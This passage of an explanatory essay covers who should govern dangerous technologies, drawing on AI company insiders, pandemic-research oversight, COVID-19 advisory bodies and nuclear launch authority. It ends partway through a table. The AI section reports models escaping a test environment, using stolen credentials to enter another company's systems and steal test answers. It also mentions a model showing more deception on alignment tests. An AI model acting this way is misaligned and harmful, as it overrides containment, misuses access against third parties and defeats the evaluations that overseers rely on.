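The people who know most about frontier AI generally work for the companies that build it. They can study new models before anyone else, and they see failures that the public may never hear about. They also have a lot of money at stake. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion. Someone who owns 0.001% of a $2 trillion company has $20 million in shares, and would lose $2 million if a safety scare reduced the share price by 10%.

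OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the company's rules for judging whether a model is too dangerous to release. Under the April 2025 version, an internal group of experts called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the decision, which the board can reverse.

The board's power to overrule the chief executive has proved weak. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, quoting an article in The Atlantic, says they had already discovered that he had not been forthcoming with them about several matters, including a breach of the company's Deployment Safety Board procedures. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within a week, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. Tech Brew, summarising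 a New Yorker investigation, reported that his allies had since filled the board.

In 2023 Anthropic announced a Long-Term Benefit Trust in an attempt to separate control from profit. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and would eventually choose a majority of its directors. But Anthropic also said that a large enough majority of shareholders, whom the trust is supposed to restrain, could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

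Companies can change their own safety commitments too. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a unilateral commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety rules, according to TNW's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on how to control superintelligence. The New Yorker found that the team got only about 1% or 2%, Tech Brew reports.

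Insiders sometimes hold back. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, after it did badly on alignment tests and showed more deception. Both companies also took steps to pause training that summer while they investigated unauthorised actions by their models. Yet Nolan reports that OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August. Little more than a week later, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Pachocki left room for some further scaling, so he wasn't quite contradicting the company, but a company can evidently employ people who see the danger and still continue.

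The companies have less freedom over releases than over training. In June 2026 the White House used national security powers to force Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, and describes these restrictions as having few rules and little transparency. Outsiders have no good way to check whether the government's reasons for stopping a release are sound.

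### A staff letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of several rival AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, meaning AI systems' work on their own successors. More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, and the programmer Simon Willison later gave the number as 1,324. The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. thezvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted governments to prepare for a slowdown but did not ask anybody to begin one.

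The statement followed a breakout at OpenAI that month. Two of the company's models escaped from their closed environment during a cybersecurity test and reached the internet. They used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and steal the test answers. Hugging Face had far less information about the models than OpenAI did, but it detected and contained the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

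Staff who are sincerely worried have a reason to ask the government for help instead of just slowing down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that two companies each gain 2 if both race, and 3 if both slow down and so avoid some disasters. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gets nothing. Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 0), so both race and end up with 2. A rule that made both slow down would give them 3 each.

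Tyler Johnston, who founded an AI watchdog group called the Midas Project, told Nolan that such strong agreement among bitter rivals is a warning to take seriously. Rivals are less likely than colleagues to copy one another, although these people read much of the same research and had just heard about the same breach. The statement is weaker evidence that they would make good guardians. Signing it put little burden on their employers, since it did not call for any company to give up anything immediately.

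### Two resignations and a call for more

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September, after three years of research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they didn't trust any rival to be as careful.

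Two senior Anthropic researchers publicly supported parts of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said in a personal capacity that more senior employees are more concerned. When TNW reported on the resignation, it said Anthropic had not issued a corporate response.

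Coxon is a good witness when judged by his interests. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. Hubinger and Marks were criticising a company that still employed them. Telling investors that the company can't yet control what it hopes to build is an unlikely way to sell shares, which is a reason to doubt the occasional suspicion that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful.

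However, a novice should trust some parts of this testimony more than others. Coxon could directly observe what his colleagues believed and how the companies behaved. The 10% estimate is a forecast about an unprecedented event, and working at Anthropic doesn't give Hubinger a track record of predicting such events. All three had also worked at the same company and seen much of the same evidence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent observers.

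David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI in the autumn was more directly about oversight. He had led the writing of its safety reports for 12 major releases and helped draft its Preparedness Framework. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI's practice of releasing models, finding problems and fixing them makes failures inevitable, and that the failures grow as the models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slower planning. He also thought stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies.

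OpenAI replied, in a statement quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It said it was expanding its work with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring. The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra release supports this reply, but it shows only that OpenAI caught one problem, and Robinson's complaint was that the company's culture would let others through. Outsiders can count cancelled releases much more easily than they can judge a culture, so they depend on people like Robinson to tell them about it.

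Access to such people is easily lost. Days before Robinson's essay appeared, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. The company said the researchers had violated its policies on handling sensitive information. That may well be true, and a company developing dangerous technology needs such policies. But the policies also let the company decide what its safety staff may tell the public.

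On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, published an essay called *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. If many people follow this advice, more of the best-informed experts will be free to advise governments and the public without a financial interest in development. But the companies' own safety teams may become less cautious. Suppose that ten members of a team of 20 think their company is reckless, and six of them leave. The share who hold that view falls from 50% to 29% (four of 14) without anybody changing their mind. A government that later consulted this team would get a more reassuring answer, even though the evidence about the danger was the same.

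Resigning is therefore most useful if governments have a way to use what the people who leave know. Otherwise, one more resignation may achieve little. Fortune (2026) counted Coxon's as part of at least the fifth notable departure or mass statement over safety since 2023, and the race had continued after each of the earlier ones.

### Regulation that suits the regulated

Some critics worry that AI companies want regulation because it would shut out their rivals. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November proposals for legislation "regulatory capture". The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit.

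Safety rules can favor large companies without explicitly restricting competition, because many of the costs of complying are fixed. If tests and audits cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on them, while a start-up with $100 million in revenue spends half. Anthropic has also called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on answers from another developer's model. This might keep dangerous abilities out of the wrong hands, and it would certainly protect Anthropic from cheap imitators. Willison quotes Anthropic as denying that it has ever advocated a ban on open-weights models, which anyone can download and run.

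A rule can benefit the company that proposes it and still make everybody safer, just as a careful airline might gain from strict safety inspections that its competitors would fail. So Sacks's charge is a reason to examine the details of Amodei's proposals, but not a sufficient reason to reject them. The relevant details include whether a rule binds the company that asked for it and whether it exempts small developers that pose little danger. Amodei supports giving the government the power to block risky training, and that power would apply to Anthropic as well. Opponents of regulation have interests too. Sacks, for instance, made his career as a technology investor and executive.

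The companies don't claim the right to be guardians. In its blueprint for a federal framework, OpenAI says that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules. A government that sets the rules will still have to find people who understand frontier models. Many will come from the companies, where they may have shares, friends and hopes of a future job. If the government instead hires people who have never worked at these companies, it will depend even more on what the companies choose to tell it.

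## What happened when experts governed pandemic risks

Biologists have helped govern pandemic risks for about fifty years. They have written safety rules for their own experiments, judged which results were safe to publish, and advised governments during COVID-19. They had the power to decide in some cases but could only advise in others, so we can ask what giving them more power would have changed.

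### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford University learned to make recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Their first molecule included DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals. Other scientists feared that such DNA could get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says that Berg agreed to hold off because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe. Many scientists entering the field were biochemists, who could make new organisms but thought of viruses as chemical reagents and had not learned a microbiologist's safety habits.

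In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments, though no law required anyone to comply. The following February, about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025) describes them as mostly American scientists, with some representatives of companies and government agencies and 16 journalists. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments, and to keep postponing the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund much of the country's medical research, issued similar guidelines in 1976.

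At Asilomar, the same group of scientists estimated the danger, weighed it against the value of their research, and decided what to do. They had little evidence about whether modified bacteria could survive outside a laboratory, so caution was reasonable, and it required little sacrifice. *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study in reducing risks, examines how easy it was for scientists to delay their research. It was probably much easier than it would be in an established industry, because few laboratories could do the work and nobody was selling products made with it. Later research and experience reassured most biologists, and the NIH began to relax the rules in the late 1970s. If the scientists had overestimated the danger, they had lost some time but could correct the mistake.

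Distillations reports that James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response". By then the scientists had lost some control of the debate. Legislators wanted to regulate the research, activists wanted to ban it, and the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had asked a board of citizens to consider it.

The organisers of Asilomar kept biological weapons off the agenda. According to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), they knew many participants were worried about weapons, but they feared an alarmist overreaction and said a 1972 treaty already covered the subject. The Soviet Union had signed that treaty, but when it sent three scientists to the meeting, it was planning secret weapons work with the new techniques.

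The organisers could not have been expected to know about the Soviet plans. Western governments learned how large the Soviet programme was only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. But the organisers did know that the treaty had no inspections, so it was a poor reason to avoid the subject. The Asilomar rules made accidents less likely, but they could not stop a government that wanted to make a weapon. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* reports that biological weapons were on the programme at the fiftieth-anniversary meeting in 2025.

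### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, announced that they had made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread between mammals. More than half the people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died, although doctors had probably missed many mild cases. The natural virus rarely passed from one person to another. NIH had paid for both studies.

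The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, reviewed the two papers after the teams had done the work, so it could advise on who should learn the details but not on whether to make the viruses. In December 2011 it unanimously recommended that the journals publish the papers without important details. Only selected scientists would see the full versions, as National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance* explains. The advice was not binding, but CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports that NIH agreed with it and that the journals, *Science* and *Nature*, delayed publication. In January 2012 researchers who worked on the virus agreed to pause their work.

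A World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in February favoured full publication. At the end of March the NSABB changed its mind. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and a vote of 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further revision. NIH said the board had considered clearer information in the revised papers, the views of more influenza specialists, security information and unpublished data on the disease. The board now thought the results would help people monitoring bird flu.

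New evidence is a good reason to change a recommendation, but the reversal also shows that a unanimous vote can mean little, since the board's unanimity lasted only about three months. Its members had all read the same two manuscripts, so anything unclear or missing in the manuscripts was unclear or missing for all of them.

One member, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained to NIH afterwards that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers for the March meeting to produce the result they got. He thought too many of the speakers had an interest in continuing this kind of research. His complaint shows that an independent expert board can still depend on officials for much of what it hears, though it does not prove that the second recommendation was wrong.

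The board had estimated the risks and judged whether the benefits justified them, but others made the decisions. NIH accepted the new advice in April, while the Dutch government was using export controls to stop Fouchier from sending his revised paper to *Science*, according to CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012). The Dutch soon gave permission, and both papers had appeared by the end of June. We still don't know which recommendation was better. No one is known to have misused the papers, but that would be the most likely outcome even if publishing them had carried a 1% chance of disaster.

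### From a pause to a ban

Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the researchers ended their voluntary pause in January 2013 and the US government published new rules the next month. In 2014, federal laboratories had a series of accidents. Staff at one may have been exposed to live anthrax, and workers at another found forgotten vials of smallpox. None of the accidents involved the bird flu experiments, but they weakened the claim that the best laboratories did not make such mistakes. In October, the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function research that could make influenza and two dangerous coronaviruses more harmful or easier to spread.

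Experts' estimates of the risk differed by a factor of more than three million. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby had estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory had between a 0.01% and a 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier made different assumptions about his own laboratory's precautions and concluded that an accident there would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years.

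Funding became possible again in December 2017, after what Klotz and Koblentz count as six years of debate. The Department of Health and Human Services would review risky proposals before funding them. This corrected the main weakness of the 2011 review, which came after the work was done. Klotz and Koblentz thought the principles reasonable but the review process too weak.

The NSABB began discussing further reforms in January 2020 but suspended the work so its members could deal with the pandemic, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2023). It made its proposals three years later, and new rules followed in May 2024. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Lipsitch gave the rules an A minus but was disappointed that the government would not tell the public more about the projects it reviewed. Wolinetz (2024) told a Senate committee that policy seldom moves as quickly as science.

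In May 2025 President Trump ordered stricter rules to replace those. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, said at the signing that the public could now say "no, don't take this risk" (quoted in Reason, 2025). The order's deadlines passed without a new policy, and the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) came out in July 2026.

The policy bans federal funding for research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and could seriously harm society. If a project only might fit that description, a new review body must first examine it and make a recommendation to the agency that would fund it. The body will include specialists in microbiology, public health, ethics and law enforcement, among other fields. Its members must have no conflicts of interest, and it must publish an annual report. It may check up to a quarter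 of the projects that researchers have declared harmless. A false declaration would therefore have at least a 75% chance of escaping a random check, so the policy relies heavily on researchers fearing the penalty, which can be five years without federal funds.

An elected president made the main value judgement here, that some research is too dangerous to support whatever its benefits. Experts will decide which projects that covers, and the definitions give them a lot of discretion. Under these definitions, research does not have "the potential" for a bad outcome if specialists think the outcome is possible but highly unlikely. This sensibly avoids reviewing everything, but it suits catastrophic risks poorly. An experiment with a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a pandemic that would kill 10 million people has an expected toll of 1,000 deaths, even though most people would call the pandemic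 highly unlikely.

Scientists gave the policy a mixed reception. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), Wain-Hobson, a virologist and longtime critic of such experiments, welcomed the ban and the review of doubtful cases. Lipsitch thought the government could apply the rules in ways that ranged from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports the American Society for Microbiology's objection that the ban would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. If the society is right, the harm will be hard to see, because nobody can identify a vaccine that a cancelled project would have produced.

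NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said that projects flagged in 2025 would stay paused until NIH had set its own requirements. The policy gave agencies 120 days to issue guidance in one passage and 180 in another, so the deadline was either 17 November 2026 or mid-January 2027. Laboratories that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow equivalent procedures, and Jones Day (2026) noted in November that stopping all such research in the United States would take a new law. NIH is also replacing the guidelines that grew out of Asilomar. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), which followed meetings around the country with researchers and members of the public, proposes to extend them from recombinant DNA to all biological hazards.

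### Britain's plan for influenza

Britain entered 2020 with a pandemic strategy from 2011 that planned only for influenza. The Irish Times' *British public let down by flawed planning for Covid pandemic, inquiry finds* (2024) reports the findings of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by former judge Heather Hallett. The strategy dealt with the effects of an outbreak instead of trying to stop it spreading, and it ignored the economic and social consequences. The government virtually abandoned it when COVID-19 arrived.

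It was reasonable to prepare for influenza, which had caused four pandemics since 1918, but not to prepare for influenza alone, even given what people knew then. SARS, a coronavirus, had killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003. MERS, another coronavirus, caused a serious outbreak in South Korea in 2015, and British health officials held an exercise on it the next year.

The inquiry blamed both the experts and the ministers. Its *Report and Recommendations In Brief* says that advisers were not free enough to express different opinions and that "groupthink" often weakened their advice. Ministers heard too narrow a range of scientific views and often failed to challenge them. Civil Service World's *Covid inquiry* reports that several former politicians, including David Cameron, also told the inquiry that groupthink was part of the problem.

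When experts share an error like this one, a large panel is little better than a small one. Officials and influenza specialists estimated the danger, and successive health secretaries approved the plan. Hardly anybody weighed the possible harm of closing schools and businesses, because the planners did not expect them to close for long. Nobody corrected the mistake until the virus revealed it.

### Advice and delay in Britain

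The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advises British governments in a crisis, first met about the new virus on 22 January 2020. In *The Year the World Went Mad*, which the inquiry took as evidence, the epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse writes that in that month he and his colleagues expected mild cases to spread the virus and thought a vaccine was unlikely to be widely available within a year. They also expected that large numbers of cases could overwhelm contact tracing, and that governments would then need to restrict gatherings and close schools and workplaces. Woolhouse wrote this with hindsight, but other evidence confirms that some scientists gave early warnings.

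Ministers did not act on them urgently. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* says that Britain tested too few people to see how far the virus had spread, and that the health department gave misleading assurances. But the advisers were not united in calling for a lockdown. The government first tried to slow the spread, and on 13 March SAGE's minutes recorded a unanimous view that trying to suppress the virus completely would cause a second peak. The prediction was reasonable, but it was a weak argument against suppression, because a later peak would give doctors time to find treatments and perhaps a vaccine.

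By 13 March it was clear that there were several times as many cases as people had thought. The government advised people to stay at home as much as possible on 16 March and ordered a lockdown on 23 March. The inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, and cited modelling in which this would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by July. A large effect is plausible, because if infections double every three and a half days, they quadruple in a week, but the exact figure depends on a model of something that didn't happen. A lockdown on 16 March would also have given the government only three days to react to the new case numbers, so fair criticism of the delay has to focus mainly on February, when the government could have expanded testing and prepared.

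The autumn of 2020 is a clearer case of politicians ignoring good advice. SAGE recommended a short "circuit breaker" lockdown on 21 September. Ministers chose weaker restrictions, infections kept rising, and England began a second national lockdown on 5 November. The inquiry thinks an earlier circuit breaker could have shortened or even prevented that lockdown. The Welsh government was also slow. Advisers called for further restrictions on 5 October, but it didn't start a two-week "firebreak" until 23 October. Scotland imposed strict local measures sooner, and cases grew more gradually there. The inquiry's criticism of the delays doesn't rely on hindsight, because governments had already been through the first wave.

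Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, explains that SAGE gives scientific advice and does not make policy. One submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) complained that the slogan "following the science" obscured this, because politicians also have to weigh other considerations. In practice, ministers did not tell SAGE clearly what they were trying to achieve, so the advisers had to guess how many deaths, lost school days and closed businesses the government would accept. Ministers responsible for schools and the economy could have argued about these trade-offs in Cabinet, but the Cabinet was often left out.

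### Sweden's expert agency

Sweden gave its experts more influence. The Swedish constitution protects government agencies from ministerial interference in particular cases, and governments usually follow the agencies' advice. In 2020 the Public Health Agency led the response, with its state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, as the public face. The government limited gatherings and moved older pupils to distance learning, but it kept primary schools, shops and restaurants open and relied mostly on voluntary measures.

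Many Swedish scientists disagreed with the agency's strategy. About 2,000 doctors and researchers signed a petition for tougher measures in March, and in April a group of 22 researchers publicly attacked the strategy. By the end of June about 5,300 Swedes had died of the disease, a death rate per person roughly five times Denmark's and more than ten times Norway's.

The government appointed a Corona Commission that summer, chaired by Mats Melin, a former judge. In its first report, in December 2020, the commission found that Sweden had failed to protect people in care homes, mainly because the virus had spread widely in society. Its final report, in February 2022, was more favourable than many critics expected. The commission concluded that relying mainly on advice and voluntary action had been broadly right. Over the first two years of the pandemic, Sweden had one of the lowest rates of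 excess deaths in Europe. But the commission thought the country should have taken stronger measures in February and March 2020, including closing some indoor venues for a time, particularly because it had no good plan to protect the elderly.

These two findings are compatible, because a country can choose a sensible long-term policy and still start it too late. Comparisons with Norway and Denmark suggest that early action saved lives, while the comparison with the rest of Europe suggests that long closures were not always necessary. Neither comparison is conclusive, because countries also differ in health, housing and luck.

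The commission's most important criticism for judging expert control was that the government had relied too much on one agency, whose assessments were ultimately the responsibility of a single person, its director-general. The agency estimated the risk and in effect decided how much disruption was worth accepting, although the government remained formally responsible. Swedes could vote against their government but had no vote on how the agency weighed old people's safety against children's schooling. Some critics gave the agency too little credit for considering harms to education and mental health, which a count of COVID-19 deaths leaves out. But how to weigh those harms against deaths was a political choice that ministers should have made openly.

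### Whether the virus was airborne

On 28 March 2020 the WHO announced on social media that COVID-19 was not airborne. It believed that people mostly caught the virus from surfaces or from droplets that fell to the ground within a metre or two, so it advised them to keep their distance and wash their hands. If the virus also lingered in the air, people could catch it from across a badly ventilated room, and opening a window might protect them better than cleaning a table.

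The WHO had some reasons for its view. COVID-19 seemed to spread much less easily than measles, which everyone agreed was airborne, and most known infections were between people in close contact. But particles floating in the air are also most concentrated near the person who breathes them out, so those infections could have happened by either route. There was already contrary evidence from a choir practice in Washington State on 10 March, which one person with symptoms attended with 60 others. Up to 52 of them fell ill. The county's investigation was public by May.

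Some of the strongest critics came from other fields. Lidia Morawska, a physicist who studies airborne particles, and Donald Milton, an expert in environmental health, published an appeal in July 2020 that 239 scientists supported. Days later the WHO accepted that airborne spread might occur in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. It described the airborne route more plainly in April 2021, but its public advice didn't say without qualification that the virus was airborne until that December.

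Part of the resistance came from an old mistake. Medical guidance commonly said that only particles smaller than 5 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) stayed in the air, but physicists knew that much larger ones could. In 2021 a group that included the engineer Linsey Marr and the historian Tom Ewing traced the figure to a confusion between the size of particle that reaches deep into the lungs and the size that falls quickly. Generations of doctors had learned the figure from the same textbooks, so their agreement was almost no evidence for it.

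The WHO was also choosing how much evidence to require, which depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Telling hospitals that the virus was airborne could have made the shortage of protective masks worse. But telling people to open windows carried little risk, so it was worth doing long before the proof was complete. The WHO could have given that advice while saying that airborne spread was still uncertain. Instead it stated a disputed conclusion as fact, which made the later correction more embarrassing and probably slower.

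Other governments did not have to wait for an international consensus. In March 2020 Japan began telling people to avoid closed spaces, crowded places and close contact. Britain had advisers who understood ventilation, including Catherine Noakes, an engineer who led SAGE's group on the environment and later gave evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). Her group wrote a paper on ventilation in September 2020. The government's slogan that month was "Hands, Face, Space", and Hallett's report dates the addition of "Fresh Air" to March 2021, after the country's deadliest winter of the pandemic. The slow international consensus therefore explains only part of Britain's delay.

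### What more expert power would have changed

If SAGE could have ordered restrictions in September 2020, England would probably have had a shorter and less deadly autumn wave. This is the best case in the record for expert power. In early March that power would have achieved much less, because many advisers also favoured slowing the virus instead of suppressing it. In Sweden the experts already had most of the influence, and the commission criticised the government for not questioning them enough. If the WHO could have imposed its view of how the virus spread, Japan's advice might have been illegal.

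Challenging expert advice can also do harm, however. On 20 September 2020, the day before SAGE recommended a circuit breaker, Prime Minister Boris Johnson met a small group of scientists with different views. Three, including Tegnell, were sceptical of lockdowns. It was reasonable to hear them, but a government that doesn't want to act can always find an expert who disagrees, and in a fast epidemic infections can multiply several times during a week of argument.

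The record therefore supports challenging experts more when they prepare plans and decide what counts as good evidence, and giving their advice more weight once a danger is growing and delay is harmful. It does not support letting them make the value judgments alone. The most useful critics were usually scientists from other fields, such as physicists on airborne spread. Laypeople might have been more useful at Asilomar, where the participants chose which dangers to discuss, or in Sweden, where the agency made trade-offs on everybody's behalf.

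These cases are an unrepresentative sample, because governments hold inquiries into disasters but seldom into disasters that experts prevented. Including the specialist-led campaign that eliminated smallpox by 1977 would make expert authority look much better. But even a good system needs a way to find its mistakes quickly. Sweden's commission published its first findings during the pandemic, within six months of its appointment, while the British inquiry didn't publish its first report until July 2024.

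## The danger of control by a few

The experts who governed pandemic risks mostly gave advice, and others could usually overrule them. Nuclear weapons are different, because one person can start a catastrophe before anybody has time to object. According to van Buuren's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons*, President Richard Nixon boasted in 1974 that he could pick up a telephone and millions of people would be dead 25 minutes later. He had that authority, and every American president since has had it too.

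### Who can launch a nuclear weapon

Only the president can authorise the use of American nuclear weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains. Military leaders can advise against it, but they must pass on and carry out the order if the president gives it. They might refuse an order they thought unlawful, though the president could then replace them. During an attack, the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. A Russian missile takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and officials would need much of that time to detect the launch, confirm it and report it.

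The person with this power need not know much about nuclear war. Physicists, generals and intelligence analysts understand the weapons, but they can only advise and obey. Dahl thought nuclear weapons were the best case for guardianship. But American launch authority isn't guardianship, because nobody becomes president by showing special fitness to make this decision.

The US president's sole authority to use nuclear weapons began as a safety measure. According to Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, President Harry Truman reserved the decision for himself at the end of the Second World War to restrain his generals. Since the 1960s, special locks have also stopped officers from using the weapons without permission. Truman's rule does not, however, protect against a reckless or mistaken president. If 20 commanders could each launch a weapon, and each had an independent 0.1% chance per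 year of doing so wrongly, the chance that at least one did would be about 2% a year. Giving the decision to a president alone would then make the country safer, unless that president's own chance of a wrongful launch was above 2%.

### What the weapons require and what governments choose

Nuclear weapons limit democracy in several ways, and governments could remove some of these limits by changing their strategy. In *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, van Buuren works out which ones. Van Buuren counts a policy as democratic if citizens can control it by voting, organising, or taking part directly.

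Nuclear weapons themselves limit public control over their use. A conventional war needs soldiers and factory workers, who can refuse to take part, but a handful of people can fight a nuclear war, and it may be over before anyone else can object. It may also kill the voters and destroy the courts that would have held the leaders responsible. The victims would include people all over the world, yet even if every American and Russian could vote on a war between their countries, only about 6% of humanity would have a say.

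It is less clear that a single person has to make the decision. That is necessary only if a country must be able to retaliate, must do so within minutes, and wants an elected leader to give the order. None of this applies to a first strike, because no missile is on its way. In 1985 the United States estimated that it would have two or three days to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first if the Soviet Union attacked Europe. Even retaliation can often wait, since submarines would survive an attack and could fire weeks later. India plans to retaliate after a delay, and American policy allows the president to "ride out" an attack before responding.

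Waiting can also weaken democratic control, because the elected leaders may be dead by then. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister with orders for that situation, and France seems to have arranged for the decision to pass to an unelected official whose identity is secret. So a country that insists on being able to retaliate has to choose between one elected person deciding in minutes and a few unelected people deciding later. Van Buuren calls the first "nuclear monarchy" and the second "disordered nuclear oligarchy".

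Secrecy also depends partly on strategy. A government may want to threaten nuclear war without ever intending to fight one. It can't tell its voters this without telling its enemies too, so voters can't find out which candidates are bluffing. Van Buuren suggests that governments could be much more open if they accepted that the mere existence of their weapons deters attack. That may be true but is hard to test, because we can't observe the wars that deterrence prevented. When a mistake could destroy the country, leaders have a strong incentive to keep more secrets than they need to.

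Those secrets also hide mistakes. American officials denied nuclear accidents and understated what the weapons cost. Nuclear documents take 57 years on average to become public, so voters might not be able to read about a dangerous practice until long after the officials who approved it have left office. Secrecy also helped the French government expose thousands of civilians to radioactive fallout during nuclear tests in Polynesia.

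Van Buuren concludes that nuclear weapons can never be fully compatible with democracy. This conclusion relies partly on the demanding standard that everyone whom a decision affects or threatens should have a say in it. Many ordinary national policies, such as those on carbon emissions, would also fail that standard. But the case for sharing the decision to strike first among more people doesn't depend on it, and governments could do this without giving up their weapons.

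Several members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's power to order a nuclear strike alone. *Nuclear war shouldn't come down to just one person* (Peters, 2026) describes a bill that would require the defence secretary to certify that an order for a first strike was valid and legal, unless there was warning of an attack. Steven Andreasen and Anthony Lake, who both worked on national security in the Clinton administration, want Congress to require the president to consult its leaders first. Their Los Angeles Times article, *No single person should have the power to launch nuclear weapons* (2026), followed President Trump's threat in April, during the conflict with Iran, that "a whole civilization will die tonight".

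Consulting congressional leaders would involve people the president cannot dismiss, but they could not stop the strike unless the law also required their approval. The defence secretary could refuse to certify the order, but the president can dismiss the secretary. Peters admits that any such check trades speed for restraint. This seems worthwhile for a first strike, because there is usually time to consult others. Dumbacher reports that 61% of Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority, but thinks Congress is unlikely to pass such a law soon.

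### When any one of several people can act

A catastrophe can also happen because too many people can act alone. In 1859 many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who thought a few would do little harm. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to illustrate the unilateralist's curse. If several well-meaning people can each start a project, and each relies on their own estimate of its value, the most optimistic person decides for everybody whether it goes ahead.

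Suppose five AI developers are each considering the same dangerous project, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge it correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so if any one of them may proceed alone, the chance that the project goes ahead is 41%. If at least three of the five must agree, that chance falls to about 0.9%.

The problem is roughly the reverse of Condorcet's theorem. As a group grows, its average estimate tends to get closer to the truth, but its highest estimate tends to get further above it. Bostrom and colleagues model the errors as normally distributed. If a project's true value is one standard deviation below zero, each person has about a 16% chance of thinking it worthwhile. With four people, somebody starts it about half the time.

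Strict rules prevent more disasters but also block more good projects. The table compares four rules for the five developers. It assumes that each developer also has a 10% chance of judging a safe project dangerous.

| Who must approve | Dangerous project goes ahead | Safe project is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 41% | 0.001% |
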